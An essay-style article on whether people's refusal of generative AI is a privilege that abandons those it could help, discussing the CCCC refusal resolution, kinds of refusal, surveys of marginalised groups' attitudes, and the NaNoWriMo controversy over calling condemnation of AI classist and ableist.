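# The objection that refusing AI is a privilege and abandons people it could help

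## What refusing a technology means, and three objections to it

Refusing a technology means deciding, for stated reasons, not to build, adopt, use or permit it. Indigenous and feminist scholars developed the idea, and researchers in computing and education, artists and workers have since taken it up. Much of the recent argument concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. Refusal is narrower than non-use, which covers everyone who does without a technology, including people who lack the money, access or interest. Critics make three main objections. They say that refusal is easy only for people with other options, that it leaves less careful people to build the technology, and that it keeps useful tools from people who need them.

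On 6 March 2026 members of the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an American professional body for teachers of college writing, passed a resolution affirming the right of students and teachers to refuse generative AI in the writing classroom. The resolution, published in CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), cites academic freedom, the way AI models flatten differences of language, and studies that cast doubt on how much time the products save. Thirteen days later a part-time writing teacher replied in a blog post, *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026). The teacher asked how at-will employees, whom a university may dismiss at any time, could refuse when the university requires AI literacy in its curriculum, and wrote that the tenured professors who helped draft the resolution "should have known better".

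Another blogger, in *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026), doubted that writing teachers had any requirement to refuse. In a 2025 survey by the American Association of University Professors, 15 per cent of faculty reported that their institution mandated AI use, while 81 per cent had to use learning-management systems (the software through which universities run their courses) with AI features built in. The blogger could find no American college that required writing teachers to bring generative AI into their teaching. If nobody orders teachers to use AI, a teacher on a short contract can refuse it almost as safely as a professor can, which makes the charge of elitism much weaker. However, a teacher whose contract comes up for renewal every term may feel pressure to use AI even without a written order.

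The defenders of refusal soon ran into trouble. On 24 July the executive committee of the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), CCCC's parent body, announced that it would decharter CCCC. Sano-Franchini, Adisa and colleagues (2026), in *How NCTE Effectively Shut Down AI Resistance, Before Shutting Down CCCC*, accuse the council's leaders of delaying and obstructing two critical resources on generative AI in the preceding months. This is one side's account, and the order of events does not establish that AI caused the break.

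### Four acts under one name

Some of the confusion in disputes like this one comes from the word "refusal," which is used for at least four different acts. They differ in who decides and who loses options.

A designer can refuse a technology by declining to build it. The makers of Procreate, a popular iPad app for digital art, will not add generative AI because they believe it is built on data theft and devalues human creativity. Abramovich and Ma's *Evaluating Refusal* cites this decision as refusal turned into company policy. It limits customers' options only slightly, since an artist who wants an image generator can open another program. Customers lose more when the company has no close competitor, or when it withdraws something they already rely on, as some companies have done with face recognition.

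A person can refuse a technology by declining to use it. Nugent's *The right to not use AI at work* (2026) describes two American workers who won permission not to use AI in their jobs: Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina who cited her beliefs as a Unitarian Universalist, and David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky who cited his as a Humanist. Both employers agreed, so neither case set a legal precedent. In cases like these the worker makes the decision, which mostly limits her own options, but she needs permission from someone above her. Some of the artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) had to use generative AI against their wishes. Abramovich and Ma, building on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, use "coerced choice" for a choice in which one option carries an automatic penalty. A personal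 refusal can also make work for somebody else. The part-time teacher who objected to CCCC's resolution sets a podcasting assignment that requires ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis program. The teacher could devise a substitute for one or two students but saw no way to do so in a course of many dozens.

An institution can decline to adopt a technology, as when a school district decides not to buy a product or a university bars it from assessed work. Administrators or a faculty committee make the decision, which limits the options of students and staff, some of whom would have chosen differently. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that for many disabled students the tools that universities now treat as a threat to academic integrity are part of how they learn. An institution can respond by granting an exemption, which permits a use within the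 wider ban.

Finally, legislators can ban a technology. A ban removes the option for everyone in the jurisdiction, including people who wanted the technology and firms that would have built it carefully. Zong (2025), in *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31*, a talk on how people resist data collection, counts campaigns for such bans as refusal too. A ban may therefore start with people who had no other effective way to refuse.

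CCCC's resolution concerned personal use. It is a mistake to attack it as a ban, because teachers who want to use AI still can, though they face the awkward question of what to do with students who opt out.

### When designers should hold back

The argument for declining to build a technology is older than chatbots. Baumer and Silberman made it in 2011 in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, a paper for researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Studies in the field commonly end with implications for design, and Baumer and Silberman wanted researchers to give equal value to the finding that nobody should build anything. They offered three questions for reaching that finding. Could an equally viable low-tech or no-tech approach replace the technology? Does the technology cause more trouble or harm than the situation it addresses?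 Does it solve the actual problem, or only a version that a computer can handle?

Baumer and Silberman illustrate the low-tech question with a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden and map its warm and cool spots, so that tomatoes can go in the warm ones and greens in the cool ones. Gardeners have made such decisions for hundreds of years without sensors. Someone would have to develop, test and maintain the devices, then dispose of them, including their toxic chemicals, once the weather had ruined them. Baumer and Silberman suggest asking nearby gardeners, who know the soil and the rainfall. Their example of harm is a handheld device for taking notes in church, which worshippers feared would disturb their "inner stillness". Their example of a problem replaced by a computable version is the carbon calculator. A user can learn from it that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol one,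 but not what happens to the battery or whether a bicycle would be enough.

Whether a low-tech alternative is viable depends on who is using it. Most writers can type a draft instead of dictating it and having AI tidy up the transcript. But Sharon Schindel, a freelance writer with shredded tendons and nerve compression, explains in *Stop shaming the use of AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that a few minutes of typing makes her arm burn. She dictates everything and uses AI to remove stray editing commands, cursing and transcription errors. A designer who thinks only of writers who can type comfortably will wrongly conclude that the software is unnecessary.

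Baumer and Silberman, who had built systems themselves, headed one of their closing recommendations "Don't Stop Building". They thought the field could achieve more by building fewer systems, in the places where computing fits especially well. They also proposed studying what happens when someone removes a technology from a setting, which they called "extravention". Such studies would test the claims of both refusers and their critics.

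### Refusal from below

Refusal can also come from below, from the people a system operates on rather than its designers or regulators. *Data Refusal From Below* (Zong and Matias, 2023) starts from the people whose data others collect, and defines refusal as saying no to how somebody collects or uses data and rejecting the collector's processes, goals or authority. In his 2025 talk, Zong described it as saying no without having permission to say it. Zong and Matias complain that scholars have mostly studied what designers and policymakers can do, and warn that this entrenches a theory of change that relies on the goodwill of elites.

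They compare refusals on four facets. Autonomy concerns how a refusal serves individual and collective interests; time, whether it answers a past harm or prevents a future one; power, how far it makes change possible; and cost, whether it can reduce or redistribute the penalties that refusers suffer. Two of Zong's cases differ widely on these facets. One family tried to hide a pregnancy from the algorithms that target online advertising by paying in cash and watching what they typed into Google. They acted for themselves to prevent a future harm, bore the burden alone, and left advertising unchanged. In Canada, government health surveys had systematically left out First Nations groups, which may have deprived them of resources that officials allocated using the data. The groups developed their own health survey and presented it to the government as the data they wanted officials to use to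 understand them. Their refusal was collective, responded to a past wrong, and offered an alternative.

The survey also shows that people can refuse and want access at the same time. People had been excluded, and part of the remedy was to reject the government's way of counting. Zong observes that computer scientists conventionally treat non-use as deprivation and conclude that they need to improve the product, which assumes that people wanted it. That assumption is sometimes right, because some people want a tool but cannot afford it. They have not refused it, and critics of refusal are often thinking of them.

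### Refusal in schools

*Refusing Educational Technology*, a 2026 essay by Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, applies the idea to schools. It defines refusal as protecting a place and its people from a technology by blocking its entry when one can reasonably anticipate more harm than good. Refusal is therefore conditional, and a school can meet the burden of proof by showing a reasonable expectation of harm, without waiting for the damage to occur.

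Shah and colleagues defend that default with historical examples. Thomas Edison claimed in 1913 that silent films would soon replace books in schools, and later inventions were also hyped and then had limited effect. Self-paced online courses, which enthusiasts had hoped would reduce inequality, mostly helped wealthy people who already had a formal education. Shah and colleagues contrast this record with medicine, where new drugs go through years of vetting. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because those years also harm patients whom the drug would have helped, and they write little about the corresponding harm to students who wait.

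They describe three forms of refusal, according to who is refusing. In curricular refusal, teachers teach against a technology as well as about it, and present not using it as a legitimate option. Bureaucratic refusal means sidestepping an order from above. When one district required all its teachers to attend training in lesson planning sponsored by a generative AI company, a teacher there joined colleagues and university researchers to investigate whether the technology would help with a problem of practice at all. In administrative refusal, the people in charge refuse. A superintendent can run a small pilot before signing a long contract, and a school board can demand independent, peer-reviewed evidence. Several of these examples are milder than the word "refusal" suggests, since a pilot postpones the decision and the teacher's inquiry could have ended in adoption.

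Shah and colleagues concede that refusing can lead to a reprimand or the loss of a job, and that generative AI is already so widespread that avoiding it completely will not be practical or desirable for everyone. People who cannot refuse outright can still ask why they should use the technology, what harm it might do, how families and communities can share in the decision, and what evidence would persuade them that refusal was no longer the best option. The last question matters most for telling a considered refusal from a fixed dislike, because people who answer it have to say in advance what would end their refusal.

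An opinion piece from the University at Buffalo argues that nobody can effectively refuse what they have not learned, and that letting students try would widen the gap between people who can evaluate generative AI and people who cannot. This seems right about a student who never looks at the technology, but it applies less to curricular refusal, which has students examine why generative AI is spreading and who profits.

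### Three objections, kept apart

The **privilege objection** is the claim that refusing AI is easy only for the well-resourced, and that others should therefore discount or reject the refusal. Someone could accept the factual premise and deny the conclusion. Advocates of refusal already grant part of the premise. Hult (2025), in *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, quotes the guide on which CCCC drew, which defines refusal as something people choose "when and where we are able to do so".

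The privilege objection can hold when the other two do not. For example, a university might buy an AI marking tool that marks worse than the teaching assistants did. A tenured professor could ignore the tool without consequence, while a lecturer on a one-term contract would not dare to. Refusing would be a privilege here, but no student would lose anything by the professor's refusal, and no careless engineer would take over the tool's design because of it.

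The **ceding objection** is that when careful people refuse to build a system, less careful people build it instead. It applies most directly to designers, and it depends on whether someone else is ready to build the system after they leave and would do it worse. *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution*, from Writing Commons, gives related advice in its title, and that advice makes most sense if the technology will arrive whether or not writing teachers take part.

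In February 2026 an AI agent called Einstein appeared, promising to log into a student's learning-management system and complete entire courses. It vanished within 48 hours after a trademark dispute, but *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* notes that anyone with modest coding skills could replicate it from open-source parts. Suppose its makers had instead withdrawn it out of conscience. The objection that refusal cedes a technology to less scrupulous people would have been sound, because such people could have rebuilt Einstein within weeks. The privilege objection would have been weaker, because the makers would have given up a product that was drawing enormous attention. So would the objection that refusal abandons people the technology could help, since it is difficult to name a student who needs a machine to take a course in their place.

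The **denial objection** is the claim that refusal keeps a useful tool from people who need it. It succeeds only if the tool works for the person in question, the refusal actually prevents them from using it, and they are worse off than at the baseline, meaning what they would have had if nobody had offered the tool. Without the last condition, turning down any product would count as a deprivation.

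A small magazine's unpaid editors, several of them disabled and none well off, might reject any submission that involved AI. They would lose good work and spend extra hours checking submissions, so nobody could call the rule a luxury, and it wouldn't change any software company's plans. But a contributor who works as Schindel does could no longer submit. The denial objection would apply to this magazine, and an exemption for cleaning up dictation would meet it.

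In actual disputes, people usually combine the objections. Henderson's *NaNoWriMo sells out to AI* quotes the organisers of National Novel Writing Month, who put classism, ableism and privilege into a single sentence against condemning AI. Schindel does something similar, with more support, in her answer to the columnist Bret Stephens, who had urged his readers never to write with AI. She replies that a blanket "never" comes easily to a person who can take the stairs. This criticises Stephens's position, and would be just as true if no editor had listened to him. She also complains that such a rule leaves no room for writers like her, an objection that depends on editors and readers enforcing the rule. She asks, too, for a say in setting the limits, which an exemption drafted by someone else would not give her.

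## Privilege: who can afford to refuse AI

People who call refusal a privilege usually argue that those with money, status or other help lose less by refusing AI, and that most people who urge refusal are in that position. They conclude that the advice is unreliable, or unfair to everyone else.

In *The Privilege of Refusing AI*, a Venezuelan who learned English as an adult and now advises company founders makes the objection in full. The adviser writes that executives who warn against AI have long relied on research assistants, ghostwriters and editors: "They always had AI. They just called it staff." When an immigrant or a single parent gets similar help from software, people call it laziness or cheating. The adviser thinks that anyone who doesn't use AI is losing ground to founders who learned the tools. The adviser also thinks warnings about AI deter the wrong people, because a wealthy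 engineer in San Francisco will read one and carry on building, while a single mother in São Paulo will close the tab.

The argument depends heavily on this last claim, because a rich person's refusal does little harm to anyone poorer unless it spreads. The adviser offers no evidence for the claim. It also fits badly with the premise that refusers are privileged, since the privileged person in the example keeps using AI.

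### Cost, power and standing

"Privilege" can refer to what someone loses by refusing AI, whether she has the power to refuse at all, or whether she has the standing to recommend refusal to others. Critics often shift from one meaning to another.

The objection that some people can't afford to refuse AI is about fairness. An illustrator with savings can turn down a client who wants AI images, while one with rent due may not be able to. That is a good reason to make refusing easier, for instance through a contract clause, but it does not show that the images are any good or that the illustrator with savings ought to take the job.

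Some people cannot refuse AI because somebody else makes the decision. One 3D artist in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* does not use image generators but has had to work from pictures that clients generated. A graphic designer has gone a long time without updating Photoshop and still has to keep turning off new features. If few people have the power to refuse, that is a reason to give it to more people rather than ask those few to give it up.

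An argument about standing easily turns into judging a claim by its author. Suppose a tenured professor says that AI feedback pushes students towards one standard dialect. Her salary doesn't affect whether this is true, and anyone can check it by reading the feedback. If she says that refusing is worth the trouble, her position does matter, because she would escape most of the trouble and may have underestimated it. A reader should then ask people who would face it. Similarly, the adviser's clients are founders learning to use AI, which is a reason to check the adviser's figures but does not make them wrong.

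### The same charge against people who quit Facebook

Critics said much the same about people who quit Facebook. Portwood-Stacer's *Media refusal and conspicuous non-consumption* draws on about 100 web and print publications from 2006 to early 2012 and interviews with 20 people who had chosen to stay off the site. Quitting publicly suggested superior taste, so it looked like a performance of elitism. Portwood-Stacer argues that this may keep observers from seeing quitting as a criticism they could act on themselves, and concludes that refusal is a limited political tactic against media platforms. Her study covers how quitting comes across, not whether the quitters were well off or had good reasons. But the impression of elitism is a practical problem for anyone who hopes others will follow.

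In *The Ethics of Quitting Social Media*, the philosopher Simpson answers the moral version of the charge. The critics he discusses agree that social media does harm, but they think it is wrong to quit while disadvantaged people would lose too much by quitting. Simpson grants that this is partly true, but he argues that people feel they have to use the big platforms largely because everyone else does. If many people left, staying away would be easier, and disadvantaged people could leave too if they wanted. The objection therefore makes sense only if mass quitting is impossible, and critics who scold people for quitting help make it impossible.

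The adviser makes the same assumption about AI: "Refusal does not stop the shift. It just removes your voice from it."

Simpson's reply only partly applies to AI. Facebook is useful mainly because other people are on it, so it becomes less useful as they leave. A program that tidies up dictation works just as well if nobody else uses it, so mass refusal would not make it easier for a writer with damaged tendons to do without. His reply works better where the pressure to use AI comes from what other people do. Managers who see some of their staff finish faster may shorten everyone's deadlines, and a third of the visual artists reported shorter expected turnaround times. Artists and their customers can also create pressure against using AI. One respondent said that most fan conventions ban AI from the areas where artists sell their work. Another, a scientific illustrator, said that art directors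 immediately blacklist anyone they catch using it.

Simpson's argument also gives secure people a reason to refuse before others do, since they can best withstand the consequences while refusal is rare. The part-time writing teacher who attacked the resolution on refusing AI comes close to agreeing. In *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI*, the teacher suggests that more tenured professors could teach writing-intensive classes, because they have more power to refuse AI and shape policy on it. If that is right, the professors' mistake was to affirm the right to refuse without doing more to exercise it.

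### Refusing and doing without

*Beyond The User* (Satchell and Dourish, 2009) gives a provisional list of six kinds of non-use, which helps to separate people who refuse AI from people who cannot get it. Refusal corresponds to active resistance, a considered effort to keep a technology out for reasons such as privacy, health or politics. People who cannot get AI fall under disenfranchisement, which is exclusion by money, geography, poor infrastructure or a design that ignores someone's impairment.

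The other four kinds are easy to mistake for one of these two. Lagging adopters have not got round to using a technology yet. Disenchanted people use it grudgingly, or only in part, and miss what it replaced. Displaced users get the benefit through somebody else, as when one villager owns a telephone and relays messages for the rest. Some people are not interested.

Usage figures don't show why people don't use a technology. Satchell and Dourish describe a trial in which four smokers were to blog from their phones about quitting. None of them quit, and they blogged less because they did not want to tell the world they were still smoking. Anyone who saw only the falling numbers might have tried to make the software easier to use.

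The adviser's figures raise the same difficulty. A Microsoft report cited by the adviser found that 24.7 per cent of working-age adults in wealthy markets used AI in 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. American households earning over $100,000 are more than twice as likely to use generative AI as those earning under $50,000. The adviser attributes these gaps to a lack of electricity, internet access, digital skills and money for paid subscriptions, and says they have little to do with interest. If so, most of the gap is disenfranchisement, and persuading columnists to stop criticising AI would do almost nothing to close it.

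The adviser's claim about women is better supported. Women have 22 per cent lower odds than men of using generative AI, according to a working paper the adviser cites, which drew on 18 studies and 143,000 people in 25 countries. They also report less confidence with the tools, more ethical concern and a fear that others will judge them for using AI. Ethical concern is a reason to refuse AI, but fear of judgement may put off women who would like to use it, and people who call all AI use lazy or shameful bear some responsibility for that.

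### Who dislikes AI

The Luddites, who broke machine looms in nineteenth-century England, were textile workers, which makes them a clear case of refusers who were not privileged. Satchell and Dourish, following the historian E. P. Thompson, write that the Luddites did not oppose new machines in general but resisted the loss of the old arrangements for setting prices as industrial capitalism took over.

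*AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations in the U.S.* (Haimson, Mayworm and colleagues, 2025) compared how different groups of Americans regard AI. The University of Michigan School of Information, where Haimson teaches, describes the survey as nationally representative, with 742 participants. Non-binary and transgender people reported the most negative views, and women were less positive than men. Disabled people were more negative than non-disabled people, and according to the school this was especially true of those who are neurodivergent or have mental health conditions. The pattern may not hold for disabled people who use AI mainly for tasks such as describing images.

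OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarizes the paper and gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more positive. Non-binary people averaged 3.84, transgender people 4.12, disabled people 4.68 and women 4.96. Black respondents averaged 5.26, about half a point above white respondents, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. These numbers are second-hand and the vendor has a commercial interest, but they agree with the university's account where the two overlap.

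The scores count against the idea that only comfortable people dislike AI, but they do not show that marginalised people reject it. Only non-binary respondents scored below the middle of the scale, so the average disabled respondent was mildly favourable, though less so than other people. Black respondents were more favourable than white ones, and a critic of refusal could fairly cite them. The summary also warns against using Black respondents' optimism to justify harmful systems, because that optimism may be a way of coping with institutions that treat them badly. That caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to interpreting unfavourable answers.

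Disliking AI is also different from refusing it, and two studies look at people who refuse. The visual artists' survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, covered 378 professionals whose work the researchers had verified. Of these, 85 per cent never used generative AI in their work and 99 per cent disliked it. About three quarters made their living mainly from art. Two thirds identified as LGBTQ+, 25 per cent as disabled and 19 per cent as transgender.

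The sample leans towards refusal, however. The first author, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited most of the artists through social media and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. The researchers acknowledge that this could attract people with strong and negative opinions. Most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. The 85 per cent figure therefore cannot be generalised to all visual artists, but the survey shows that many people refuse AI while depending on the work it threatens.

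For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. They recruited through Reddit and Twitter and asked for positive as well as negative attitudes, but most of the people who came forward were sceptical. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Many objected that companies had trained the models on artists' work without consent, or feared for artists' jobs. One had stopped putting art online and shared it only in person, giving up most of a potential audience. Another felt guilty for having once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. Some refused AI for only part of their work. A science fiction writer, for example, would never let it write her stories but had used it to edit pitch letters.

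Only one of the 15 queer artists in Taylor and colleagues' study made a living mainly from art, and most were in their twenties. A critic could say that the others gave up little by refusing AI, because they did not need it to pay their rent. That is probably true of many of them, but people in that position include hobbyists on low pay, and it is a stretch to call them privileged. Taylor and colleagues warn that their participants do not represent all queer artists, and call for research on those who favour generative AI.

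These studies all group people by gender, disability or race, or select them by identity or occupation. The privilege objection is mostly about money and security, and a disabled professor with tenure has more of both than a healthy temp. The survey of visual artists included a question about income, but the published results do not relate income to refusal. The objection also concerns people who urge refusal in public. They may well be better off than those who quietly agree with them, and newspaper columnists and tenured committee members probably are. The premise may therefore be true of prominent advocates but false of refusers as a whole, and criticizing the advocates does not answer the illustrators who refuse.

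### Is pessimism a luxury of rich countries?

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, directs the charge of privilege at whole societies. "It's a luxury to be pessimistic," she told Abdelsattar (2025) in *Fear is a privilege*. In *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) contrasts the despair about digital technology she finds in the West with the hope of young people in the Global South, many of whom came online as phones and data plans became cheap. She accepts that fears about surveillance and control are legitimate, but says people should weigh them against the whole range of human experience.

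Arora's explanation is that people judge a technology by where they started. Mobile data in India was once prohibitively expensive and is now among the cheapest in the world, so Indians who came online recently have seen an obvious improvement. She describes Venezuelan refugees in Brazil who run small online businesses and use AI to make content, and single mothers in the Philippines who make short AI films while their children sleep. These cases are good evidence that people with very little can find AI worth having, but weaker evidence about the motives of people in rich countries. In the interview, Arora says, without giving figures, that statistics show Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. She also mentions that their populations are older, which could account for part of the difference.

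Being pessimistic about AI is also different from refusing to use it. According to the figures the adviser cites, people in the wealthy countries that Arora calls fearful use AI much more than people in the countries she calls hopeful. Arora's description and these figures could both be right, since people can be hopeful about a tool they cannot afford and pessimistic about one they use every day. If so, critics cannot treat Western pessimism as mass refusal.

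Arora also describes people with little power who stay away for good reason, and whose pessimism is not a luxury. Many women choose not to be online because of deepfake pornography and misogyny, and she calls their reluctance a rational response to an unsafe environment. This is active resistance in Satchell and Dourish's sense, though it comes close to exclusion, since safer platforms might bring the women back.

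According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Arora planned to use "the privilege of pessimism" in her book title until she tried it on two Americans with opposite politics. The phrase excited one and upset the other, and she chose *From Pessimism to Promise* because she did not want words that shut people out of the discussion. A post on the blog of the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute takes up her argument in a form that people who refuse AI could accept. It urges scholars to keep criticising digital technology, but to direct their criticism at determinism and the belief that technology can solve every problem, instead of at hope. Simpson also found determinism behind the complaint about quitting social media.

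### A right to decline

Advocates of refusal often answer the charge of privilege by pointing to where the idea came from. The CCCC resolution credits Black and Indigenous feminist scholars, including Ruha Benjamin, Tina Campt and Audra Simpson. For Simpson, who writes about Indigenous people in North America and Australia, refusal is a way for a people to repeatedly tell outsiders who they are and what their rights are. This history disproves the claim that comfortable people invented refusal, but a professor with a permanent post is still in a different position from the people who developed the idea.

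Many people who refuse AI have something to lose by it, which weakens the charge of privilege. The visual artists split roughly into thirds according to whether their bosses or clients encouraged AI, discouraged it or did neither. Encouragement came mostly in formal employment, and one artist's former boss had said employees who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI. Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged it. A steady salary therefore did not always make refusal easier, although it is the security critics usually have in mind. Over half the artists felt they had lost bargaining power, and only 12 per cent belonged to a labour organisation. Still, the people who would lose most by refusing are also the most likely to give in, and praising those who keep refusing does not help those who give in.

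A protected right to refuse AI would help people for whom refusing is now too risky. If a lecturer on a short contract can refuse without losing her job, refusal is no longer a privilege of the tenured. The unequal risk of refusing is therefore a reason to protect the right. Under the CCCC resolution, teachers who use AI should explain why, get consent before putting a student's work into an AI program, and ideally offer alternative assignments that do not isolate the students who choose them.

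But affirming a right does not protect anyone. The blog post *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* points out that a legal right needs a law or contract behind it, and that the resolution has neither. It adds that under the principles of the American Association of University Professors, a faculty's collective choice of courses and materials overrides one member's preference. A department could therefore require AI despite a lecturer's objections. It could also decide together to do without AI, which might protect a vulnerable lecturer better than a right of her own, because she would not have to refuse alone. Some people do have individual protection, such as Maus and Durman, who cited their beliefs. A colleague who merely thought the software was bad at the job might not have succeeded.

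Opt-outs create extra work for teachers, as in the part-time teacher's podcasting course, and the resolution acknowledges that their profession relies heavily on underpaid part-time teachers and graduate students. The blogger thinks that offering opt-outs in a course built around AI amounts to running two courses at once. The part-time teacher proposes that registrars flag courses that use AI so that students can choose accordingly. That would work well for electives but badly for a compulsory course where every section uses AI.

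CCCC, the organisation that affirmed the right, is meanwhile being dissolved. NCTE's *CCCC Transition Team Previous Updates* (2026) attribute the decision to problems of governance, falling participation and finances, and do not mention AI as a cause. A transition team is now looking for a place to keep archived copies of CCCC's position statements.

The remaining objection is that students who refuse AI will fall behind. Writing Commons complains that a return to handwritten essays in class does not match the writing students will do at work, and the adviser warns of losing ground. CCCC answers that writing courses should pay attention to industry without letting it drive them, because students also write to take part in civic life, work through their feelings and connect with others. That is true, but a student with debts may reasonably care more about getting a job.

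One better reply is that a student who never learns to draft and revise may also fall behind. The same resolution mentions recent studies of learning loss among inexperienced writers who use generative AI. Abstaining for one course is also unlikely to do lasting harm. The adviser recommends that beginners choose one tool and use it for thirty days. If that is roughly how long it takes to get started, a student who avoids AI for a term can catch up over a summer. Employers also differ in what they want, as the artists' experience with art directors shows.

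The worry about falling behind applies more to students who would not encounter AI outside class. A student with a paid subscription and relatives in office jobs will learn to use it whatever her writing teacher does, while a poorer student may have a chance to learn only in class. Curricular refusal partly addresses this worry because students still study the technology. NCTE plans resources this autumn that treat digital literacy as a foundation for generative AI literacy in college writing courses and give special attention to students from diverse educational and linguistic backgrounds.

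## Speaking for others: disabled and poor people as a reason to accept AI

The adviser who calls refusing AI a privilege speaks partly from experience and partly for the single mother in São Paulo, who is a made-up example. Much of the argument about refusal involves speaking for others in this way. Critics of refusal say that disabled and poor people need AI, refusers say that the same people need protection from it, and sometimes neither side has asked them.

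Disability activists object to being spoken for with the slogan "nothing about us without us", which means that nobody should make decisions that affect disabled people without their taking part. The principle covers who takes part in a decision but not what they should decide, so it offers little help when disabled people disagree, as they do about AI.

### The NaNoWriMo statement

National Novel Writing Month, or NaNoWriMo, began in 1999 as a challenge to write 50,000 words in 30 days. Hundreds of thousands of people took part at its height, according to Publishers Weekly's *NaNoWriMo Nonprofit Shutters* (2025). In 2023 the organisers told participants that they were welcome to use AI if it helped them, but that having ChatGPT write the entire novel would defeat the purpose. At the end of August 2024 they posted a new position on their help pages, saying that they neither supported nor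 condemned any approach to writing, but that the "categorical condemnation" of AI "has classist and ableist undertones". 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’* quotes both statements.

The organisers gave three reasons, which the fan news site File 770 reproduced. Some writers cannot afford to pay a person for feedback, so AI is a practical choice for them. Writers also differ in ability, education and command of the language they write in, and some cannot see the faults in their own work without help. Finally, publishers are less likely to offer contracts to writers from under-represented minorities, who may then have to publish their own books and pay the costs upfront. The organisers did not name any disabled or poor writer who had asked them to take this position.

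Four members of NaNoWriMo's writers' board publicly resigned within days of the statement, according to WIRED's *NaNoWriMo Organizers Said It Was Classist and Ableist to Condemn AI*. One of them, the novelist Daniel José Older, accused the organisers of hiding a business decision behind language "used to fight actual injustices". Ellipsus, whose writing software excludes generative AI, withdrew its sponsorship.

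Some critics suspected that the organisers were protecting a sponsor, ProWritingAid, which had recently added AI functions to its editing software. Literature & Latte, which makes the writing program Scrivener and was also a sponsor, gave a more innocent explanation in a forum thread, *NaNoWriMo 2024 AI statement*. It said it had learned that an unpaid volunteer wrote the entry in a misguided attempt to offend nobody. Others in the thread doubted this. Neither side offered proof, and a sponsor's influence would not make the organisers' reasons false.

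Several of the angriest replies came from disabled writers. C. L. Polk, a fantasy novelist who identifies as disabled, told followers that the organisers were in effect claiming that disabled people don't have what it takes to make art. Jenai May, who is neurodivergent and had volunteered for NaNoWriMo for about ten years, called the position disgusting. Boss Rush's *NaNoWriMo’s AI Stance is a Blow to Disabled Creators* (2024) describes 15 years spent learning the craft and a struggle on some days to string words together, but says of letting AI do the writing, "I'd sooner quit."

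Other people took a position in between. A dyslexic user of Scrivener's forum relies on Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, and complained about "fundamentalist anti-AI opponents", but would never use AI to generate anything creative. Mignon Fogarty, known for the language-advice series Grammar Girl, wrote in her newsletter, AI Sidequest, that she agreed writers could do whatever they wanted with AI, but she still resigned from the board. According to the publishing journalist Jane Friedman, Fogarty believes that people can have legitimate reasons for opposing AI "that have nothing to do with being classist or ableist".

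The organisers soon replaced the reference to "undertones" with a claim that condemning AI outright would ignore "classist and ableist issues". They also acknowledged that bad actors in AI were harming writers, and called AI too large a category to endorse or reject as a whole. Later they replaced the entry completely, and after several changes they declared "a position of neutrality".

At the end of March 2025 NaNoWriMo announced that it was closing, but its troubles had started before its statement on AI. Its email to members described six years of financial struggle. Reactor's *NaNoWriMo the Nonprofit Organization Is Shutting Down* reports that in 2023 the board also received complaints that staff had mishandled an accusation of child endangerment against a volunteer. Kilby Blades, the interim director, thought the events of the past year had done far less damage than the many members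 who assumed the service was free and never donated. Blades had an obvious interest in playing down the dispute over AI, but the financial problems did begin before it.

### What the organisers got right and what they assumed

Much of the statement was true. Many amateur novelists cannot afford an editor, and writers differ in ability and in their command of English. The conclusion also holds against anyone who condemns every use of AI by every writer, because that person has to condemn Sharon Schindel, the freelance writer with shredded tendons, for having AI tidy up her dictation.

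But few of the critics went that far. The Boss Rush writer treated spellcheckers as accepted practice. Cass Morris, a novelist who resigned from the board, wrote in Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024) that she had no objection to software that helps medical researchers analyse huge datasets. Both were objecting to programs that generate prose. A writer who cannot see her own mistakes needs someone or something to point them out, but that doesn't show she needs a program to write the chapter. The organisers had made nearly the same distinction in 2023. In 2024 they used "AI" for both kinds of help, and so they defended generated prose with reasons that support only editing.

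In Literary Hub's *NaNoWriMo defends writing with AI and pisses off the whole internet* (2024), James Folta charitably reads the organisers as wanting to welcome everybody and seeing AI as something like dictation software. He objects that novelists express themselves through their choices of scene, sentence and word, so a program that makes those choices replaces the writing.

Polk's complaint depends on the same distinction. Successful novelists have editors, and nobody concludes that they lack talent. Saying that a disabled writer might want help with editing is therefore not insulting, but saying that she needs a machine to write her novel is. The organisers' wording could be read either way.

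They also assumed that a writer without money has nobody to ask for help. Morris pointed out that critique groups are free, in person and online. Rebecca Thorne, a novelist who had taken part since 2008, told WIRED that the whole purpose of the event was to meet people and exchange work for free. The organisation had spent 25 years introducing writers to one another and should have thought of this. Still, swapping drafts takes time and confidence, and someone who works two jobs or writes in a second language may get little from it. Free help from other writers therefore weakens the organisers' point about cost but doesn't remove it.

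Their third reason was the weakest. If publishers discriminate against minority writers, cheap editing may save those writers some money, but it won't stop the discrimination.

### A disability justice case for refusal

Some disabled people themselves argue for refusing AI. In *Disability, Technoethics, and Power* (2025), a zine, or small self-made booklet, Andrea Puglisi and Anna Boutin-Cooper write as disabled people and ask whether readers are prepared to refuse generative AI. They base their argument on disability justice, a framework that the activist and performance group Sins Invalid set out in ten principles, including leadership by the people most affected, interdependence, collective access and solidarity across disabilities.

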